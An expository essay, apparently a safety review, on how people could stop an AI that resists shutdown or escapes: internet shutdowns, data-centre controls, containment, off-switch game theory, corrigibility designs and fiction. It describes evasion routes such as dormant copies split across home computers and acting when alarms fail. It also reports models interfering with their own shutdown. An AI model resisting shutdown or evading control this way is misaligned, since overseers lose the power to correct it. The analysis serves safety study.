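The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and keep its existing copies from working together. Vermeer examined three ways to shut down the internet.

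One option is to disrupt routing. By his count, the internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the biggest backbone companies all withdrew their lists at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, no official list of them exists, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. A newer security system for routing would make disruption easier, because its certificates all depend on five regional registries, but few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of networks with an interest in routing security, only 15% had even reviewed or tested an early version.

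Another target is the system that turns website names into numeric addresses. It has 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world, but only 12 organisations operate them. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have a better chance of reaching them all. Other servers keep copies of the records, so names would keep working for a while after a shutdown, but most lookups would fail after about a day. Software can connect without names, so an AI that had saved a list of numeric addresses could carry on, while the people trying to stop it could not open websites.

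The remaining option is to disconnect equipment. By the Internet Society's count, more than 1,500 exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Traffic is unevenly spread, however. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of it passed through data centres in a single Virginia county in 2016. Vermeer thought that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, through smaller exchanges, and over large companies' private links.

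Slower links would hinder some activities much more than others. If an AI model's files take up a terabyte, sending a copy takes a little over two hours at a billion bits a second, but about three months at a million. A plan of a thousand characters still takes less than a hundredth of a second to send on the slower link. Disrupting the main cables could therefore delay copying across continents a good deal, but coordination very little.

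Shutting down the internet to stop an AI would cause enormous disruption, since banks, emergency services, traffic control, the armed forces and much industrial equipment all use it. People would also have to find and remove the AI without the internet. They might not be able to fall back on the telephone, as administrators did during the Morris worm outbreak of 1988, because many telephone calls now travel over the internet too.

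#### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release software that fights the rogue AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the AI's copies and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer thought this was practical, since a rogue AI would already have shown that software could do it. Deleting the rogue AI's copies is harder. A hunter strong enough to defeat it might need so much independence that people could lose control of the hunter as well. But the hunter's makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

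Digital vermin would have the same problem as Welchia, but worse, because they would be designed to use up other people's computing resources. Their makers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Neither tool exists, and Vermeer called both highly speculative, though he thought they were more likely to work than the other options.

#### What each option needs

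| Option | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | It disables enough equipment. The United States has enough suitable warheads and can deliver them. The AI loses more than its human opponents do. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate on a massive scale. |
| Withdrawing routes | The US government can control nearly all the backbone companies at once, and they can act quickly. The AI cannot set up fast routes through smaller networks. |
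| Shutting down name servers | The US government can control all 12 operators at once. The AI depends on names. Stored records do not keep the names working. |
| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Nearly every country agrees. Thousands of people can disconnect hundreds of sites in time. Traffic cannot take other routes. |
| Digital vermin | It can break into computers, and adapt fast enough to compete with the AI. Ideally, people can switch it off afterwards. |
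| Hunter/killer AI | It can break into computers and defeat the AI there. People keep control of it, or it reliably shares their aims. |

Vermeer suggested combining the options in layers, starting with AI tools and keeping nuclear explosions for last. But the layers would not fail independently. An AI that could find its own routes through the network could get around both the routing shutdown and the loss of the name servers. It might also be skilled enough to defeat the tools sent after it.

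Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and put great effort into preventing one. The first conclusion is convincing for the AI he described, but it depends largely on the abilities he assumed that AI would have. Losing the name servers might seriously hinder a less capable system that relied on ordinary software, but such a system would probably also be easier to stop with local measures, which would do much less damage.

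### Preparing data centres for a shutdown

The worms were hard to remove partly because they could run on ordinary computers and needed little processing power. The most capable AI models generally need groups of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and most of those chips are in data centres. Defenders could therefore shut down data centres instead of hunting for individual copies. If all 10,000 copies ran in 20 data centres, and defenders had a 99% chance of shutting down each data centre, they would stop every copy about 82% of the time. That is much better than one chance in 22,000, even though each shutdown is less likely to succeed than each removal was.

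This works only if the defenders know where the chips are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) proposed establishing this in advance by tracking chips from the factory, gathering them in registered data centres, and inspecting the centres regularly. They also suggested switches that let the authorities turn off the chips. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

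Barnett and colleagues made a preliminary judgement of how ready each measure was. They saw no technological hurdles to tracking shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls there, but thought that gathering the chips in registered data centres would take significant effort. They gave their lowest rating, for measures without even working prototypes, to chips that could securely report their own location and to controls on personal computers. The main obstacle to the most useful measures is therefore getting governments to agree on them. Barnett and colleagues warned that tracking would become harder the longer governments delayed, presumably because more chips would already be in unknown places.

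A central switch that could turn off every data centre in a country would create a new danger. Anyone who broke into it could shut them all down at the worst possible moment, and an ordinary fault might have the same effect. A separate hand-operated switch in each building avoids this, but someone has to reach each one and know when to use it. With 20 buildings, this is manageable if staff are always on site and have practised.

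A copy of an AI that nobody is running is just a set of files, which could be stored on any large disk, inside or outside a data centre. Smaller models already run on personal computers, and better methods may let more capable ones do so. Barnett and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but weren't sure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. They therefore also proposed making it harder for an AI to spread, for example by having cloud companies and online banks check that each new customer is a real person. An AI that can't rent computers has to steal them, which is more likely to attract attention.

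### Containing before eradicating

After an escape, the purpose of containment is to stop the number of copies from growing while people look for them. Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a response plan on this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Responders would first cut off what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or power. They would then eliminate the AI, and only afterwards restore what they had cut off. If they restored it sooner, surviving copies could start spreading again, and the shutdown would only have delayed them.

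He divided containment into three levels. The lowest affects no more than a single data centre. The middle level shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The highest shuts down essential infrastructure such as electricity across a wide area and could harm billions of people. He proposed using a measure only once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the measure itself would do. Applied strictly, this rule could be dangerous when a threat grows fast. If damage doubles every hour and a shutdown takes four hours, the damage will be 16 times as great when the shutdown takes effect as it was when officials ordered it. Officials would do better to compare the harm from a shutdown with the damage they expect if they don't act.

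The method also depends on the type of incident. If many AI systems are accidentally driving one another out of control, as trading programs can in a market crash, an automatic circuit-breaker can separate them and let people reconnect them soon afterwards. Gruetzemacher wanted the breaker designed so that a fault would leave the systems disconnected. For an AI that is working against its operators, he proposed a series of increasingly strong measures, each requiring approval at a higher level and staying in place until someone has verified that the AI is gone. Responders might have only minutes to identify which kind of incident they faced, and he acknowledged that his framework does not explain how they would do so.

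#### Dormant copies

Gruetzemacher described one way an AI could survive containment. Before anyone acted against it, the AI might divide its files among many home computers and leave behind a small program that monitored the news. When reports suggested that restrictions were ending, the program would reassemble the AI. He admitted that the AI would run extremely slowly across so many home computers, but it might need to do so only until it could get better hardware.

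Finding dormant copies could take a long time. Suppose ten remain, and searchers have a 20% chance of finding any given copy each month. They would have only about an even chance of finding all ten within a year, and a 95% chance within two years. They also wouldn't know when they had finished, because if one copy remained, they would still have an 80% chance of finding nothing in a given month.

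Few societies could go two years without networks, let alone electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore argued for storing food and medicine and setting up backup power so that people could live through a shutdown. These preparations would reduce the harm from a shutdown, which would make officials more willing to order one. They would also help in other disasters, so governments have reason to pay for them even if they doubt that an AI will ever escape.

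Gruetzemacher, one of the reviewers of Vermeer's paper, also considered its hunter/killer AI. He thought it more useful for eliminating a contained AI than for containing one, because it could not cut off power or networks straight away. Vermeer's order is the reverse, with the AI tools used before the internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher's order seems better against an AI that copies itself quickly, but it has the same problem as in 1988, because a hunter cannot travel across a disconnected network. Responders would need to carry it to each site by hand or keep a separate, closely guarded network for it, built before the emergency.

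The surest way to eliminate the AI would be to replace every computer and network device it might have used. Gruetzemacher doubted that anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. A less drastic precaution is to start computers in a restricted "safe mode" and check them before returning them to normal use. Responders could also reconnect one region at a time and wait before reconnecting the next. If a hidden copy started up again, it could reach only the regions already connected, and responders would have fewer computers to search.

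## Machines that can anticipate the plan

A copy of an AI that stays hidden until restrictions end is responding to the plan against it. Such a machine can choose to act when a shutdown or containment measure is weakest, so the measure's past failure rate may be a poor guide to how well it will work against that machine.

Suppose a laboratory's alarm is out of order on one night in 1,000. If a machine goes wrong on a random night, there is a 99.9% chance that the alarm will be working. But if the machine can tell when the alarm is out, and loses nothing by waiting, it will act only on a night when the alarm is out. The chance of at least one such night is 63% within 1,000 nights and 95% within 3,000.

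Few machines would have that much information. Suppose this one correctly identifies 90% of the nights when the alarm is out, but also misidentifies 1% of the nights when it is working. The machine then acts on about 11 nights in 1,000, and the alarm is working on about ten of those, so the stop succeeds about 92% of the time. If the machine misidentifies only one working night in 1,000, the stop succeeds barely half the time. The laboratory can therefore make the stop much more likely to succeed by hiding the state of its alarm, or by adding inspections at random times, even if the alarm itself gets no better.

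A clean safety record becomes harder to interpret for the same reason. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, points out that a more capable system can better predict which attempts at gaining power people would detect, and may make only those they would miss. Fewer minor incidents could then mean that failures had become harder to see. A safe machine would also produce few incidents, so a clean record does little to show whether a machine is safe or dangerous.

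### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. Whether a capable machine would let them depends on its goals. Even a machine with no survival instinct could have a reason to resist, because it can't finish most tasks once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But if the machine also gives weight to what people want, it may have a stronger reason to comply.

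Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when the reasons for complying win. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants to do what is best for her but doesn't know U, so it works with probabilities. It has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the off switch. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Defer, meaning that it tells the human what it intends and waits. She can let it go ahead or switch it off.

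Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20, and the human knows which it is. The expected values are

act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot does strictly better by deferring if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident. For example, if it is 99.9% sure that an action is worth +10, acting has an expected value of 9.97 and deferring has an expected value of 9.99.

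Now let the human make the wrong choice 5% of the time:

act: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−20) = 9.97

defer: 0.999 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.001 × 0.05 × (−20) ≈ 9.49

The robot no longer defers, because it calculates that the human would block about 53 good actions for every bad one. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot defers only when it is less than about 97.4% sure that the action is good. That threshold rises to about 99.5% if the human errs 1% of the time.

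If the robot's confidence is justified, acting without asking is better for the human on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But if the robot's confidence is unjustified and the action is actually good only 60% of the time, the robot still acts without asking and gets −2 on average, while deferring to the same imperfect human would be worth 5.3.

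They also derived a general formula for the case in which the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

where E[π′(U)] is the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and with how closely the human's choices follow the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her choices had nothing to do with that value, as if lightning had hit the switch.

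If the robot has no uncertainty, σ is zero and only the loss remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an error-prone human. Deferring is then worth a weighted average of acting and switching off, so it can't be worth more than the better of those two options.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would ask about everything and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

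#### When the human knows more

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) showed that a better-informed human need not get more deference from an AI when the two know different things. In one example, an assistant wants to run some code on a human's computer. The assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B, and both types are equally likely. The value of running it also depends on which of three equally likely versions of the operating system the human has. Not running it is worth 0.

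| Operating system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human knows only whether her version starts with 1 or 2, the assistant does best by always asking. She allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, which is worth 1 on average. If she knows the exact version, they do best if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She then knows that any code it asks about is type B, so she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on the others, which raises the average to 4/3.

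The assistant now asks half as often, and it sometimes runs type A code on version 1.1, when she would have wanted to stop it. Nothing has gone wrong, because both players want the same result and do better on average when the assistant defers less. Someone who wants a dependable off switch would have to accept worse results on average.

### When the designers are overconfident

A robot's confidence comes from its designers or the training they gave it. Designers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes also remove the robot's reason to accept correction.

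*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a simple programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 to a human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and recommends which action to take. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine counts the loss as a gain. A machine with this error prefers the risky action whatever the human recommends. Letting the human order a shutdown before the harm occurs makes no difference, because the faulty machine expects no gain from obeying.

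In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and also faces the −50, which lowers the human's average outcome by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 from the other cases, so she loses on average whatever she does. The theorem about deference is still correct, but it assumes that the machine measures value properly, and this machine doesn't.

Carey then tried some repairs. In one, the designers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the button, it takes that route. Another repair, a large reward for shutting down, makes the sound machines shut down too, so they do no work.

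A more careful fix is to give the machine exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on, so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent the button press. This fails if the machine could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else, because it would then dismantle the button. Carey concluded that a shutdown system should be a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that overrides everything else, and that the machine should have no reason to remove it. The module could then work despite large errors elsewhere, although he left open how to design a machine that would leave it alone.

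A machine may also refuse to defer without any programming error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, that is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

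40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. People lie, change their minds and deceive themselves, and a microphone can mishear them, so a doubt of 1.2% is hardly unreasonable. Designers could program Rob to assume that people never mislead it, but it would then be bad at most work that involves people.

The game was attractive partly because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly. The machine would learn them by deferring to people. Neth objects that designers would instead need to give the machine the right starting probabilities, which is presumably just as hard. Colleagues can overrule an engineer who wrongly calculates a risk as one in a million, but a machine with that figure built in may treat their objection as the human error it was designed to allow for.

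Neth also distinguishes listening from obeying. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely, it would never expect to do worse by listening, but it might book the hotel even after she said no.

The usual way of training language models could add to the problem by making people look less reliable than they are. Developers show people two answers and ask which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who can't compare the two still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. These inconsistent choices look like mistakes to a machine that learns from them, which gives it less reason to defer to the person who made them. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove that source of apparent error.

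### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems suggest that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when doing so sets back their other goals.

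Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the conditions for the first theorem. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The theorem assumes that

1. its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
2. if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
3. it prefers a higher chance of getting what it likes better;
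4. it doesn't care about shifting probability between outcomes that it likes equally;
5. it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them;
6. it doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose an agent values running at 100 and being off at 0. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 10% chance that someone presses it, so the agent's expected value is 90. If interfering lowers that chance to 2%, its expected value rises to 98, so it interferes.

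An agent that didn't care whether its shutdown button was pressed would leave the button alone. Thornley's second theorem makes such indifference unlikely in a useful agent, because an agent that can tell good results from bad ones well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Perez adds that a more patient agent will give up more now to keep running, because it puts more weight on what it could do later.

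Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what it implies about catastrophes. In the theorem, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. A request gives it new information, since people who urgently ask it to stop probably know of some danger, and it may then prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes would also violate the sixth condition, because ignoring a request is different from acting when nobody has asked. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

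This reply works well for agents with roughly the right goals. It helps less with Carey's faulty machine, which would receive the same urgent request and still count the loss as a gain. People need an off switch most when they have got the machine's goals wrong. Thorstad answers that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that the goals will be that wrong, not just imperfect. This seems fair as a point about the prediction, but an engineer needs a much weaker reason to fit an independent stop, because the stop may be worth its cost even if such a failure is unlikely.

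Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about machines in situations unlike their training. The result assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that would have performed perfectly in the training situations. Shutdown is one outcome, while there may be many ways to keep running, so most of these goals favour running. Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He is probably right that the assumption is too strong, though a model that had seen very few shutdown requests in training would have had little chance to learn a general lesson about them.

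### Designs that accept a shutdown

#### Learning that ignores interruptions

Some AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards, and interruptions can distort what they learn. For example, if staff switch off a cleaning robot whenever it gets too close to a staircase, the robot may learn that it gets less reward near the stairs and avoid them, which is harmless. But it may also learn that it gets more reward when the staff can't reach its off switch.

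Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this. These methods estimate how good each action would be if the robot acted in the best way afterwards, even when an interruption made it do something else. As long as interruptions aren't too frequent, the robot ends up behaving as if nobody had ever interrupted it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that frequent interruptions can still reduce performance, because they keep the system from exploring. These methods also remove only what the robot would have learned from past interruptions. A machine that can work out from a description of its switch that someone may turn it off can anticipate this without ever having been interrupted.

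#### Indifference to running time

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In one example, the game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect more coins. An agent trained to be indifferent to the game's length extends it in about half of its games, and collects as many coins as it can in either case.

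The training worked nearly perfectly on these small grids. But the agent would extend the game only half the time even if the extra moves offered 1,000 coins, so its owner could lose a lot of useful work. That loss might be acceptable for an agent with short tasks, but would be harder to accept for one that is supposed to keep a system running.

#### Putting the stop command first

Designers could also penalize a machine heavily for disobeying a stop command, but a valuable enough task would outweigh any finite penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 points and disobeying gives the machine a 1% chance of earning a million points, disobeying earns an average of 10,000 points, ten times the penalty, so the machine should disobey.

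Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose lexical priority, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A machine would first compare its options by whether they obey the stop command and would consider the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disobedience.

A machine's options rarely give it exactly the same chance of obeying commands. If it strictly put obedience first, it would give up any amount of useful work for a one in a billion better chance of obeying. It could spend all its time checking that it hasn't missed a command. Designers would have to decide how small a difference it should ignore.

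Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is also hard to learn from examples of human preferences. Whether a person wants the machine off depends on what she has just told it, and choices between pairs of answers are a poor way to teach an infinitely large difference. Perez adds that the machine's surroundings must be able to cope when it stops, and a chemical plant may not cope with a sudden stop.

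*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of goals that guarantees deference in a one-round version of the off-switch game. Neth sees a general dilemma in such proofs, because stronger assumptions make it possible to prove more, but about fewer machines.

#### An AI that wants to be off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown an AI's first goal and useful work its second. The AI would do the work while it was too weak to achieve the first goal. If it became dangerously capable, it would use its new abilities to shut itself down.

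He proposes placing the AI in two sandboxes, one inside the other. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a simple button that the AI can press to switch itself off. Every ability that worries the developers should give the AI a quick way to reach the button. For example, if they fear that the AI will gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page that shuts it down when it visits. If they fear that it will manipulate people, they can let it out of the inner sandbox for solving puzzles about how people think, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating someone.

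The arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary alarm because the AI has a reason to set it off instead of avoiding it. Developers can also combine it with other safety measures. But they need to think of every dangerous ability and provide an exit for it, just as engineers need to find every route out of a test environment to block them all, and engineers have trouble completing that list. If developers miss an ability, a dangerous AI could remain inside and still influence the world through its users.

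Conitzer discusses many other weak points. Before shutting down, the AI might make large changes in the world to ensure that nobody switches it back on. It might choose a destructive way of being shut down. Training might give it a different goal from the one the developers intended, and tests might not reveal the difference. People could also come to depend on an AI that had never managed to reach the button, and then lose it when it finally did.

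The design also depends on what the developers do after the AI shuts itself down. The shutdown shows that the AI was more capable than they expected, but it also stops the AI from earning money, so they may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it. If they do this every time, they will eventually have an AI that can't easily reach the button but can do much else. The scheme protects people only if developers stop building stronger AI once one has shut itself down, which Perez regards as the assumption that no engineer can guarantee.

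### The experimental evidence

In controlled experiments, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown, sometimes despite instructions to allow it. Perez notes that the dilemmas in these experiments are stylised, that the models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models interfere with shutdown in ordinary use.

Researchers also disagree about what resistance to shutdown means. Thorstad argues that the most comprehensive study covered a single task with no serious consequences, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer. This suggests that the models were trying to finish their task under confusing instructions, and gives little support to the idea that they valued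 their own survival. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding, but that is less useful to someone who needs to shut the machine down immediately and has no time to find the right wording.

The rates are lower in less dramatic settings. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models misbehaved about 16% of the time when the motive was to resist shutdown, compared with 26% when it was to save effort. A rate of 16% would be far too high for a stopping device, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model in ordinary use would have that motive.

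Some agents obey shutdown commands too readily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to. Training agents to obey every stop command more readily could make this worse. Requiring proof of identity would help, but it could delay a genuine stop. A sensible compromise might be to let many people pause an agent and require proof only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or transferring control.

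### Controls outside the model

The designs above all try to make the machine cooperate. People can often stop it without its cooperation because, as Perez points out, its output acts only through an ordinary program that they can halt. If a model tries to send an email, for example, that program holds the account's password. Once people cancel the password, the account can send no more emails, whatever the model writes.

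For a particular system, it is useful to ask what the program is permitted to do and who controls its permissions. An instruction in the model's prompt doesn't settle either question, because the model may weigh it against other instructions, which it can't do with a permission the program lacks.

This protection lasts only while the model can't reach the controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a flaw in ordinary software. An agent that has stolen a password or copied itself to another company's computers no longer depends on the original program. A model can also persuade a person to do what its own program is not allowed to do.

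Operators can reduce the first risk by issuing passwords that expire after an hour unless a separate system renews them. To stop the agent, they only have to withhold the next renewal, and a stolen password soon stops working. An agent that foresaw this would have to take control of the renewal system before the shutdown, while its operators still had time to notice.

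## Failed plans in fiction

Writers imagined machines that resist shutdown decades before any laboratory tested whether real ones would. In many of their stories, the plan to stop the machine fails because of a specific mistake. The stories aren't evidence of how real machines will behave, but some of these mistakes would be just as serious in a real plan.

### A switch nobody can use

In Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine. One engineer throws the switch, and another asks the machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." The first engineer leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses it shut.

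Nobody can plan for the lightning, which is the punchline of a joke. The engineers made a more ordinary mistake earlier, when they connected everything before asking a single question. If they had started with two planets, they might have got their answer from a machine they could still turn off.

In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of Star Trek, the crew test an experimental computer called the M-5 by letting it run the starship Enterprise. It performs well, but it also switches off life support in empty parts of the ship and draws extra power for no clear reason. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, explains this away. Then the M-5 destroys an unmanned freighter, and Captain Kirk orders the crew to disconnect it, but a force field now surrounds it. When a crewman tries to cut its power supply, the M-5 connects itself directly to the engines, killing him in the process. It has also rerouted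 the manual controls. When four other starships arrive for an exercise, it kills 53 people on one and everyone aboard another.

M-5 would probably have been much easier to disconnect when it first behaved oddly. Kirk gave the order promptly once people could see the danger, but Daystrom's explanations had already delayed the crew past the point when it would have worked.

Kirk finally stops M-5 by arguing with it. Daystrom had copied patterns from his own mind into the machine, so it accepts that it has committed murder and deserves to die, and shuts itself down. The shutdown leaves the Enterprise crippled and unable to send messages, while the other ships have permission to destroy it. Kirk leaves his shields down and hopes that their commander will realise the danger is over, which he does at the last moment. The shutdown worked, but the crew nearly died because the other ships could not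 confirm it.

Talking a computer into defeat became a cliché of television science fiction. The idea is less absurd for language models, since clearer instructions ended resistance to shutdown in three of them. But an argument like Kirk's works only on a machine that already treats killing as wrong. Carey's faulty machine counts losses as gains, so it would have continued even after accepting Kirk's facts.

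### Power cuts and missiles

In Michael Crichton's film Westworld (1973), guests at an amusement park can fight lifelike robots without getting hurt, until the robots malfunction and one of them kills a guest. The supervisors cut the park's power. The robots keep running on reserve power, and the outage traps the supervisors in their control room, where they suffocate.

This is perhaps the easiest of these fictional failures to imagine in a real building. When the supervisors cut the park's power, the robots' reserve power lasted longer than the staff's air. The supervisors must have known that the robots carried their own power, because the robots walked around without cables, but they seem not to have asked what else the park's supply was running. Anyone who plans to stop a machine by cutting its power should list everything else on the same supply and work out how long each item will last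 without it.

WarGames (1983) begins with a drill in which many US missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers respond by giving control of the launches to a computer called WOPR. A teenager looking for video games connects to it by telephone and starts a simulated nuclear war, which WOPR then tries to win with real missiles. As it works out the launch codes, the staff consider disconnecting it, but they can't because the missiles will launch if WOPR stops working.

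Engineers call this arrangement fail-deadly, the opposite of fail-safe. It is meant to deter attack, since an enemy gains less by bombing a control centre if the missiles will launch anyway. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter for much the same reason, though officers in a bunker reportedly kept the final decision. The arrangement becomes a disaster when the owners need to switch the computer off. The engineers in the film had also treated the officers' refusals to launch purely as a fault to remove, although such refusals also protect against false alarms. War is averted when WOPR plays tic-tac-toe against itself, learns that some games have no winner, and gives up.

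### Machines protected from their owners

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about robots called humanoids, which exist to serve people and keep them from harm. They take over every job, forbid anything dangerous, and operate on the brains of people who object. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them to be safe from human misuse because an earlier discovery of his had led to a war and destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them by aiming a beam at the planet they come from, but the attempt fails. They operate on him too, and he wakes up with no memory of his past and says he is happy.

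In the 1970 film of D. F. Jones's 1966 novel Colossus, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer inside a mountain. It has its own reactor, and a radioactive moat keeps out both enemies and its designers. Colossus soon demands a link to a similar Soviet machine. The two governments allow the link, then get scared and cut it. Each machine fires a missile at the other country, and the governments restore the link.

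The designers then plan to replace the missiles' detonation triggers with fakes, which they expect to take three years. Meanwhile, programmers try to overload Colossus with an altered version of a routine test. The overload fails, and Colossus has them executed. It has also been watching the work on the missiles, and detonates two of them, killing thousands of people.

Some arithmetic suggests how poor the odds were. The United States had about 1,000 land-based missiles in 1970. If technicians had a 99.9% chance of replacing each trigger unnoticed, and each attempt was independent, their chance of finishing without Colossus noticing anything would have been

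0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or a little over one in three. The technicians couldn't learn much from early success either. If Colossus had noticed the first fake trigger and kept quiet, they would have seen exactly what they saw. Getting most of the way would have been little use, because a few working missiles are enough to threaten a country.

Sledge, the designers of Colossus and the engineers in WarGames all protected a machine against somebody else, then found that the protection also worked against them. Facebook's engineers had a milder version of this problem when their own building security slowed them down. Each protection is worth checking to see whether it would also stop the people who might need to switch the machine off.

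### Testing the off switch

The planners in James P. Hogan's novel The Two Faces of Tomorrow (1979) are more careful than most. They want to add an AI to the computer network that manages much of the world's affairs, so they first install it on a space station, under the name Spartacus. According to Comic Vine's summary, they intend to attack it in escalating tests, and to shut it down and destroy the station if they lose control of it. This is far better than connecting it to the whole network without testing it first, as the engineers in "Answer" did.

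In a chapter that Baen, a publisher of the novel, has put online, people at a briefing ask what happens if Spartacus keeps repairing whatever they break. Krantz, a planner, has no doubt that a few thousand people can take a system apart faster than its repair drones can put it back together.

Krantz may be right about the first day. Suppose 2,000 people can each remove one component an hour, and the drones can replace a total of 500 an hour. The people start well ahead, but if Spartacus can double its repair capacity every day, by improving the drones or building more, after two days the drones can replace components as fast as the people remove them. Krantz's comparison is reliable only if Spartacus can't change its drones, or if the test ends soon enough.

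Spartacus could also learn how people attack it, much as a cleaning robot can learn from being switched off. A machine that was easy to stop in the first week of tests might therefore be hard to stop in the fourth. The station's commanders would have good reason to hesitate before destroying it as a last resort, because that would kill anyone still on board.

### A shutdown that comes late

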